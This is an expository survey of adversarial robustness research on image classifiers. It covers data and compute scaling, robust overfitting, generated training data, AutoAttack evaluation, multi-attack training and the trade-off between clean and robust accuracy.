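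Replacing one ReLU unit in a network with four copies, and halving every weight into and out of each copy, leaves the network's function unchanged because each copy contributes a quarter of the original output. Together, the copies have four times as many parameters as the original unit, but the sum of the squared parameters is the same. Training can then move the copies apart, so the network can bend in four places instead of one.

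Having too few parameters can even force a model to be steeper. Bubeck and Sellke show this with a smaller version of their bump construction. Suppose a model can store only 30 numbers per CIFAR-10 image, or 1.5 million in total, so it uses a fixed projection of each image onto 30 dimensions. For data that fill all 3,072 dimensions, the projection shrinks typical distances to about a tenth of their original size. The bumps must then be about ten times as narrow to keep different labels apart, which makes their slopes about ten times as steep. This is also why the theorem requires a limit on the size of the parameters. Bubeck and Sellke prove that the law can fail without this limit for networks with three or more layers.

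The adaptive weight decay of Ghiasi and colleagues fits this account, since it shrank the weights and raised robust accuracy without removing any parameters.

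## How robustness grows with data and computing power

A network with enough parameters can learn to resist attacks on its training images but still fail against attacks on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against PGD until it classified nearly all perturbed training images correctly. Its accuracy was 87% on clean test images but only 47% on perturbed ones. On MNIST, a network reached about 90% accuracy under attack, with only a small gap between training and test digits.

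Adversarial training searches the boxes around the training images, and an unseen photograph of a ship normally lies outside all of them. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with a drawing of a network that is reliable near its training points but has an erratic decision boundary between them. The drawing is only schematic, but Schmidt and colleagues found a similar shortage of examples in a problem simple enough to solve on paper.

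### Why one example can be enough for clean accuracy but not for robustness

The problem has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and d features. Each input is yθ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature, where θ is a list of d numbers that the learner must estimate. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results and uses the averages as the weights of a linear classifier.

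Suppose that d is 3,072, every entry of θ is 1 and σ is 5. The noise in any single feature is five times as large as the signal, but it mostly cancels over thousands of features, so one training example already gives a good classifier. The attacker in this table may change each feature by 0.5.

| Training examples | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2% | about 99% |
| 10 | almost 0% | about 7% |
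| 20 | almost 0% | about 0.2% |

With one training example, the weights have an average size of about 4, and most of that is noise. The noisy parts largely cancel on a clean input, but an attack that follows the signs of the weights makes them all add up. Averaging over more examples shrinks the noise, so the attack has less effect.

Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), so that one example remains enough for a clean error of 1%. For a robust error of 1%, the learner then needs a number of examples proportional to

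ε²√d.

A hundred times as many features require ten times as many examples. Provably, no other learning method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, every method has an average robust error of almost one half.

The proof relies on the learner's uncertainty about θ. A few noisy examples give only a weak estimate of θ, and the estimate's entries are small. If every entry is below ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. The two classes then look identical to anyone who has seen only those examples. This result is compatible with Hanneke and Shaeiri's because they compared ordinary and robust learning on the worst distribution for each, while the Gaussian problem is a single distribution.

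Schmidt and colleagues also explain why MNIST is easier. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, rounding defeats the attack, as in Nakkiran's first task, and one example is again enough. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of training digits the network needed. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

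With too few examples, long training lowers robust accuracy on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. By the end of training it had dropped to 48.6%, although the loss on perturbed training images was still falling. They call this robust overfitting. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

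The simplest remedy is to use the network saved at its best epoch, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.2 points. To choose the epoch without using the test set, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images. With a ResNet-18, the epoch chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the epoch that did best on the test set.

Much of the apparent progress since 2017 also disappeared when plain PGD training was used with early stopping. It reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% TRADES had reported for the same architecture under the same attack.

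Other standard methods for reducing overfitting helped less. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD for a ResNet-18, using the best setting Rice and colleagues found for each method. Cutout blanks out part of each image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Method | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| L1 weight penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| L2 weight penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% |
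| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only training with the extra images clearly beat early stopping, and it still required early stopping because robust accuracy varied widely from one epoch to the next. Wider networks were more robust, but they also overfitted.

### Photographs without labels

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 images to the CIFAR-10 training set, taking them from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. An ordinary classifier predicted labels for the extra images, and a new network then trained adversarially on both sets. Under the strongest attack they tried at 8/255, the network classified 62.5% of images correctly, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. Accuracy on unperturbed images was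 also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9% for TRADES.

Guessed labels are good enough because ordinary classifiers are already accurate on clean images. In the Gaussian example, a classifier trained on a single input is right about 98% of the time, so it could label the next 19 inputs itself. Carmon and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the extra examples required for robustness don't need human labels.

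Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, give a more general reason. They split robust error into a part for accuracy and a part for stability. Stability means the model's answer stays the same when the input is perturbed, which a developer can check without knowing the right answer. Carmon and colleagues hid the labels of 531,000 extra training images from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and trained on guessed labels instead. Training on the true labels did at most one point better.

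The extra images have to resemble those in the task. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra images added 1.83 points, but the share of images showing a CIFAR-10 class falls as more are taken from the larger collection. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between a robust model and an ordinary one.

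### How AutoAttack measures robustness

Carmon et al. and Rice et al. each ran their own attacks, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Since 2020, most researchers have used AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third searches for the nearest point across the decision boundary, and the fourth uses the model's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

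RobustBench ranks defences by this score. It excludes defences that rely on randomness or on an optimisation loop while classifying, because attacks designed for such defences often break them, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026). All the competitive entries use adversarial training.

### Generated images

The supply of unlabelled photographs is limited, but a diffusion model can generate as many images as a developer wants. It learns to remove noise from images, then makes new ones by starting with noise and removing it. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Each epoch still had 50,000 images, typically 15,000 real and 35,000 generated, so the extra data didn't lengthen classifier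 training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a 28-layer WideResNet.

| Generated images available | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

A million generated images therefore added nine points over early stopping alone. With 500,000 or more, robust overfitting almost disappeared, so longer training now improved robustness. The same network reached 67.31% robust accuracy with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs. A larger network trained on 50 million images reached 70.69%, and 93.25% on clean images. The best earlier robust accuracy without outside photographs was 66.11%.

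Generated images give adversarial training new points to perturb around. Perturbed copies of one ship all stay inside the box around that ship, even over 400 epochs of training, while a generated ship with a different hull or background adds a new box. The perturbations are still necessary. When Carmon and colleagues trained a network on their extra photographs without attacking them, it scored 96.4% on clean images and 0% under attack.

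It is less clear why images from a model trained only on the original 50,000 images help so much. Image quality matters up to a point. Researchers measure it by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). A million images with an FID of 35.5 gave 57.78% robust accuracy, while images with an FID of 2.5 gave 62.81% and the best ones, at 1.8, gave 63.35%.

Huang and colleagues suspect that quality isn't the main factor and point to evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. Wang and colleagues think some generated images are hard in a way that helps training, because accuracy on the training images fell as they added more of them. But accuracy would fall anyway once there were too many images to memorise.

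### A scaling law for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues set out to predict how far this approach can go. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. For images statistically indistinguishable from real ones (FID 0), it is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

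where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. Doubling N or D reduces its term by only about 15%, and nothing reduces the final 0.48. A second fit converts loss to robust accuracy, as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. Together they give the following predictions at a budget of 8/255.

| Parameters | Images | Arithmetic operations | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 100 million | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 74% |
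| 3.2 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 × 10²² | 81% |
| 32 billion | 10 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 85% |
| 20 trillion | 6 trillion | 10³⁰ | 89% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 90% |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 10³⁰ operations would take 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. With the best image generators they had, the constant term is about 0.56 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to roughly 84%.

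The law also implies that, with good images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate as the computing budget increases. By this standard, the record network of 2023 was too large for its data. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images and reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack.

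Their best network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, some of them repeats. In April 2024 it reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The formula, adjusted for image quality, gives about 74% robust accuracy for a network and dataset of this size.

That agreement supports the law near the scales they tested. The 90% ceiling is much less certain, because 10³⁰ operations is hundreds of millions of times what their best network used. The law also describes only one family of networks and one training recipe. A better recipe could change the constants, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient algorithms rather than more computing.

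### Do the remaining images still show their class?

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed their labelled class. The human test mentioned earlier was run to check this, and it found that 727 of the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the study's best network were invalid. An image counted as valid if two of the four judges (three people and GPT-4) named its labelled class, or if one of the people did so with high confidence.

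In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. A perturbed deer, for example, might look like a bird. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%, so invalid images explain only part of the network's shortfall.

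The match between the two 90% figures may be partly coincidence. The same people got more than a tenth of the 2,629 images wrong even before the attack, so the perturbations didn't cause all of their errors. The attack was also aimed at the network, and an attack aimed at people might have fooled them more often. Still, 100% seems to be the wrong target for this benchmark.

### Scores in 2026

In February 2026, Huang and colleagues added another use of diffusion models. They train a classifier on generated images, and also train its internal representation of a perturbed image to resemble the diffusion model's representation of a slightly noisy copy of the original image. The table compares AutoAttack scores by date.

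| Dataset and budget | Date | Network and extra data | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | February 2023 | WideResNet, 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | April 2024 | WideResNet, 500 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | February 2026 | Vision transformer, 50 million generated images and diffusion representations | 95.13% | 72.03% |
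| ImageNet, 4/255 | February 2026 | ConvNeXt, no generated images | 71.91% | 49.40% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | February 2026 | ConvNeXt, 4 million generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | February 2026 | ConvNeXt, 4 million generated images and diffusion representations | 76.30% | 56.42% |

On CIFAR-10, the 2026 network used a tenth as many generated images as Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and it is more accurate on clean images but less robust. On ImageNet, generated images added five points and the diffusion representations added another two. The final score is only slightly higher than the 56.12% that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reported in 2024 for an adversarially trained Swin transformer. Huang and colleagues tested only medium-sized networks, so larger ones may do better.

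### Stronger tests

All these scores are upper bounds, and two newer methods look for failures that the usual tests miss. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) identifies a flaw in attacks that maximise the ordinary training loss. That loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, but an attack succeeds only if another class has a higher probability.

They give an example with two perturbed versions of one image.

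| | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Loss | Attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | No |
| Second version | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Yes |

PGD selects the first version because its loss is higher, and so misses the error. SDM works in stages, each starting from the result of the one before. It first lowers the probability of the correct class. Then it lowers the probabilities of the lower-ranked classes one after another, so that the probability they lose goes to the strongest wrong class. Liu and colleagues report that SDM beats earlier attacks with less computation.

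AutoAttack is less exposed to this flaw than plain PGD, because one of its PGD versions already uses the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. SDM could still lower the published robustness scores, and adding it to AutoAttack can't raise them. It gives no reason to think that masked gradients have been concealing errors in adversarially trained networks.

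In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, an auditor chooses training images that probably lie close to the decision boundary, replaces each one's label with the most likely wrong class, and trains the network adversarially. If the network learns the false label for one of these images, called canaries, the auditor checks whether a small perturbation can make the network predict the true label. The auditor can then move the canaries closer to the boundary and retrain.

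One experiment used Mądry and colleagues' method to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images given wrong labels to serve as canaries. Perturbations of up to 8/255 made the network predict the true label for 91.10% of the canaries it had learned. An ordinary attack with the same limit succeeded on only 36.82% of correctly classified images.

The two percentages measure different things. The auditor chose the canaries for their weakness and gave them false labels, so the perturbation only has to push each one back towards the class it resembles. The 91% is therefore not the network's true failure rate. Inserting the canaries left ordinary robust accuracy largely unchanged, so the audit doesn't alter the ranking of defences by AutoAttack. The audit is more useful to a developer who needs to know how easily the weakest cases fail, since a network with 70% robust accuracy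 can still change its prediction for some images under a perturbation far smaller than 8/255.

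## Attacks left uncovered and accuracy lost

The AutoAttack scores above measure robustness only to small L∞ changes to ordinary test images. A network that scores 70% on this test may fail almost completely when an attacker rotates the image. Widening the perturbation budget to cover more attacks may put wrongly labeled examples in the training set. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat, even without a wider budget.

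### Small changes outside the budget

The clearest failures come from MNIST networks trained with PGD at Mądry and colleagues' L∞ budget of 0.3. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated each digit by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to 3 pixels. They tried 775 combinations per digit and counted a digit as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

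| Changes tried | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 98.65% |
| Rotations only | 70.98% | 72.03% |
| Shifts only | 89.80% | 34.13% |
| Rotations and shifts | 26.02% | 1.20% |

PGD training barely changed the network's vulnerability to rotations alone, but it made the network much more vulnerable to shifts. A one-pixel shift turns some pixels at the edges of a stroke from black to white. That is a change of 1 in L∞ norm, more than three times the budget, so PGD training never produced such images.

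Training can cover these changes if it includes them. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random rotations and shifts of each image and trained on the one with the highest loss. Worst-case accuracy rose to 97.32% on MNIST, and from 2.80% to 69.17% on CIFAR-10. They chose at random because following the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and shift worked badly. On the PGD-trained MNIST network, the gradient attack reduced accuracy only to 81.23%, although the true worst-case accuracy was at most 1.20%.

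*Ensemble Adversarial Training* combined a rotation with an ordinary L∞ attack. Rotating the digits by 20 degrees gave an error rate below 5%, but an iterative attack on the rotated digits cut the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 65%. Flipping five random pixels as well brought it below 50%. An undefended network would have failed under the L∞ attack alone, so these results don't show that the defence can do worse than no defence, although Galloway and colleagues list them in support of that claim.

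Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) provide better support in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*. They added the same constant to every pixel, and the PGD-trained network performed worse on these images than an undefended one, although people can easily read a digit on a grey background. In the PGD-trained network's first layer, 29 of the 32 filters were practically zero and the other three had one non-zero weight each, so the layer only scaled each pixel and cut off values below a threshold. This removes small changes to a black background, but a large enough constant lifts the whole background over the threshold. Constants of up to 0.3 are within the training budget, so most of the damage probably comes from larger ones.

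Limiting how much any one pixel can change also leaves out large changes to a few pixels. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) dropped the L∞ limit and found examples that fooled the same network with little visible distortion.

### Training against several kinds of attack

Defenses against different kinds of attack can conflict, which limits the obvious remedy of training on every kind. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* for a task devised by Tsipras and colleagues, in which the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with a fixed probability, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of many weak features equals yη plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

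With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, their sum averages 300 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of 100, so it gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature by 2η and turn the average of 300 into −300. An L1 attacker, whose budget limits the total change across all features, can reverse the strong feature with a budget of 2, but the same budget would move the sum of the weak features by only 2.

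| Classifier relies on | Clean accuracy | L∞ budget 0.06 | L1 budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier for this task has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, which is the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

The trade-off is less severe on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against two attacks at once, using either both adversarial examples of each image or only the one with the higher loss. The table gives union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under both attacks. The budgets were 4/255 for L∞ and 2,000/255 for L1, and the spatial attack used the same rotations and shifts as Engstrom and colleagues.

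| Training | L∞ and L1 | L∞ and spatial |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ attack only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both examples | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Example with the higher loss | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best result expected without conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row is the accuracy of a specialised network on the harder of the two attacks. Training against both attacks came within about five points of that accuracy, but the computing time grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

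MNIST was harder when Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. The networks learned the threshold filters described above. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a black pixel over the threshold, but the gradient is zero until the pixel gets there, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Training therefore led to gradient masking, and attacks that don't use gradients cut accuracy to 52%. PGD's success within one norm doesn't guarantee that it will find errors in another.

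An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, using part of each budget. With a linear classifier and two norms, this gains nothing. For example, using half of each budget moves the score by the average of what the two full budgets would, which can't exceed the larger one. Mixing gained nearly as little against the CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ and L1, where accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing L∞ changes with rotations and shifts was more effective, cutting accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

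These conflicts persist in recent methods. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks. In one of its experiments, an L∞-robust CIFAR-10 network was trained for three extra epochs on one attack at a time. Training on "semantic" attacks, which resemble natural corruptions, often made the network less robust to norm-limited attacks.

*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to a multi-norm method by Jiang and Singh. It reports the best union accuracy to date for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, at two sets of budgets. The larger set allows 12 in L1, 1.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞.

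Scores from different papers may not be comparable, even when they have the same name. *Generalist++* (2025) defines "union robustness" as the average of accuracy under L∞ and L2 attacks. A network with 50% accuracy under one attack and 70% under the other would score 60%, but it can withstand both attacks on at most 50% of the images.

### Blind spots far from the training data

An attack that stays within the norm and size limit used in training can still succeed because the starting image is unusual. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured the distance from each test image to its five nearest training images in a network's internal representation, rather than in raw pixels. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), attacks on adversarially trained networks tended to succeed more often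 on images farther from the training data.

Adversarial training can leave "blind spots", which are images that the network classifies correctly but that an attacker can easily alter to fool it. Lowering the contrast of MNIST digits and brightening the background produced such images. The network still classified at least 98.1% of these digits correctly, but attacks on them succeeded far more often than attacks on the original digits.

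On MNIST, the threshold filters explain this better than gaps in the training data, the explanation Zhang, Chen and colleagues give. The table lists some of their results, ordered by how bright the background change and the attack together could make a black background pixel.

| Contrast | Background | Attack budget | Brightest possible background | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
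| 90% | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.20% |
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 93.65% |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

All 13 MNIST results from Zhang, Chen and colleagues follow this order. Attack success rises steeply just above 0.30, the largest change used in training, and the contrast and the attack budget otherwise have little effect. Distance from the training data explains little here, because the altered digits were barely farther from it than the originals.

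The effect was similar but weaker on Fashion-MNIST. With 90% contrast and a slightly lighter background, attack success rose from 6.40% to 62.60% at a budget of 0.1, while accuracy before the attack stayed at about 86%.

The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence for the role of distance because it uses unaltered test photographs. Attacks succeeded on 37.9% of the photographs the network had classified correctly, and more often on the distant ones. But distant photographs may also be harder to classify, so the correlation doesn't prove that missing training data causes the failures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues doubted that any practical amount of data could cover all the blind spots in a dataset of complex photographs. The later gains from generated images show that more data can at least cover many of them.

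### Budgets that cross the correct boundary

A wider budget covers more attacks but can reach images that belong to another class. Suppose two equally common classes are single points on a line, A at 0 and B at 0.5, and the correct boundary is halfway between them, at 0.25.

| | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Injected examples labelled A | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Injected examples labelled B | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
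| Wrongly labelled B | None | 0.2 to 0.25 |
| Wrongly labelled A | None | 0.25 to 0.3 |
| Best possible robust accuracy | 100% | 50% |

With a budget of 0.3, the training data give both labels to every point between 0.2 and 0.3. A model with its boundary at 0.35 is robust on A but not on B, and it classifies both unaltered points correctly. A model that answers "A" everywhere has the same robust accuracy, 50%, but misclassifies B even when it is unaltered.

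Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, prove that even when the perturbation budget is only slightly too large, the most accurate classifier and a maximally robust one can disagree on half of the data.

An injected example can also have the wrong label without conflicting with any other example, as with the altered MNIST digits. If the correct boundary were at 0.15, training with a budget of 0.2 would label the points between 0.15 and 0.2 as A, and no example of B would contradict that label.

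A model that learns such labels becomes too insensitive to changes in its input. With the correct boundary at 0.25, moving an input from 0 to 0.28 changes its correct label to B, but a model with its boundary at 0.35 still outputs A. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) call this excessive invariance, and found that networks trained to resist norm-limited attacks showed more of it than undefended ones. The usual robustness test compares the output with the original label, so it counts this error as a success. The certified MNIST network in Tramèr and colleagues' human test failed in the same way.

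The L∞ budget of 0.3 for MNIST is too small to include most one-pixel shifts, which don't change what a digit is, but large enough to include some changes that do.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

The task with one strong feature and many weak ones also shows how robustness can lower clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues (2018) proved that no classifier for this task can be both highly accurate and robust to the L∞ attack.

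Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of clean inputs. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of inputs, so the classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of these. In the other 95%, the attacker can reverse the weak features, which makes the input look exactly like one from the opposite class with a misleading strong feature. The classifier still gives the original label only if it would misclassify that opposite-class input, which happens at most a fifth of the time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. For a classifier with 99.9% clean accuracy, the limit is 1.9%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

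*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an even simpler example. A line is divided into short segments with alternating labels, each as long as the largest change the attacker can make. The correct classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can change its answer at any point by moving the input into a neighbouring segment. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time on both clean and attacked inputs, so it is more robust than the correct one.

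In both cases the budget is large enough to hide the information that decides the label. Chowdhury and Urner prove a limit on the loss of clean accuracy when this is rare. If 3% of inputs lie within the budget of the most accurate classifier's decision boundary, that classifier's robust error is at most 3 points above its clean error. The most robust classifier's robust error is no higher, and its clean error can't exceed its robust error, so its clean accuracy is at most 3 points below that of the most accurate classifier.

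### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues split robust error into two parts. One is ordinary clean error. The other, boundary error, is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within the budget of its decision boundary. TRADES has a separate term for each:

min over θ of E [ ℓ(f(x), y) + (1/λ) max over permitted δ of ℓ(f(x), f(x + δ)) ].

Here f(x) is the model's output. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the clean image and its worst perturbed version, whether or not the clean answer is right. This difference is at its minimum when δ = 0, so its gradient there is zero and the attack starts from a small random perturbation instead. The developer can favour either aim by changing the weight 1/λ in TRADES, whereas Mądry and colleagues' objective covers both with a single term.

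The table shows the effect of the weight on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, tested with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and increased robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points and increased robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

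A larger network trained using TRADES with a weight of 1 reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under the same kind of attack, so some of the clean accuracy it lost was avoidable. However, plain PGD training with early stopping later matched the robust accuracy of TRADES.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

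Yang and colleagues (2020) argue that ordinary image datasets don't force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Even the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are several times the perturbation budget apart, so a classifier that copied the label of the nearest training image would be right throughout the box of allowed perturbations around each training image. They blame the loss of accuracy on training methods that don't make networks smooth enough or don't generalise well.

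That shows only that a robust classifier exists for the images already in the dataset, not that training can find one that is also accurate on new images. Some conflict between robustness and accuracy may remain even with unlimited data, because some attacked CIFAR-10 images in Bartoldson and colleagues' human test no longer showed their labelled class.

Raghunathan and colleagues showed that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can also come from having too few examples, even when a single function is best for both. For example, the data might follow a staircase, with examples on only a few of the steps. A straight line through those examples may be roughly right everywhere, while a smooth curve that has to be level around each example may be far off on the steps in between. With examples on every step, the curve can be level around each one and still follow the staircase.

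Results with extra data partly support this explanation, because more data reduced the loss of clean accuracy but did not eliminate it. When Carmon and colleagues added photographs to the training set, both clean and robust accuracy rose, but a network trained on the same photographs without attacks was still almost seven percentage points more accurate on clean images.

### A separate budget for each image

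If some images are closer to another class than other images are, no single budget suits them all. Chowdhury and Urner propose limiting each training example's budget to half the distance to the nearest example with a different label. In the example on a line, the limit is 0.25, so the two sets of injected points can't overlap. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on random points within these budgets still approaches perfect clean accuracy as the data grow, provided that each input has only one correct label.

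The rule depends on how well the examples show where the correct boundary lies. On MNIST, half the L∞ distance between the closest digits with different labels is about 0.37, but changes of 0.3 can turn some digits into others.

*Blind Adversarial Training* (Xie, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) uses the model's own decision boundary to set the size of each perturbation. For each image, it finds a perturbation that just crosses the boundary. It then shortens any perturbation longer than the average to the average, and multiplies all of them by 0.9. For example, perturbations of length 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 have an average of 0.5, so they become 0.18, 0.36 and 0.45. This shrinking keeps the injected examples from crossing the boundary. But the model's boundary may be in the wrong place. If it is too close to an image, that image gets only a small perturbation, even though the boundary needs to move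 farther away from it.

Researchers disagree about how to treat images near the model's decision boundary. In *Robust Alignment* (April 2026), Wang and colleagues tested the effect of weakening the attacks on these images, using CIFAR-10 and a training budget of 8/255. They counted a correctly classified image as near the boundary if an attack with a budget of only 0.8/255 could change its predicted label. Reducing the perturbations of these images to that size, or to zero, hardly affected robust accuracy, and some reduction improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images made the network much less robust.

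Their method therefore uses a small fixed budget for images near the boundary. It also adds a consistency term. For each image, they make two versions x₁ and x₂ by ordinary augmentation, such as cropping, and attack both to get x₁′ and x₂′. The term is

ℓ( f(λx₁′ + (1 − λ)x₂′), λf(x₁) + (1 − λ)f(x₂) ),

where λ now sets the proportions of the blend. It trains the network to give the blend of the two attacked images the same output as the blend of its outputs on the unattacked versions. This encourages the output to change steadily between the two versions.

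With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method had a clean accuracy of 83.69%, up from 82.92% with PGD training, and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 47.94%, up from 46.74%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.56% to 58.53% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.02% to 25.65%. An earlier method that also trains for consistent outputs came within about 0.3 points of these results on all four measures.

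Wang and colleagues also added their method to a stronger training recipe and compared it with published results for a similar network on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Images near the boundary | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with averaged weights | Treated like the rest | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| GAIRAT | More weight in training | 78.70% | 37.70% |
| MAIL | More weight in training | 79.50% | 39.60% |
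| MMA | Smaller perturbations | 85.50% | 37.20% |
| *Robust Alignment*, stronger recipe | Small fixed perturbations | 82.76% | 51.65% |

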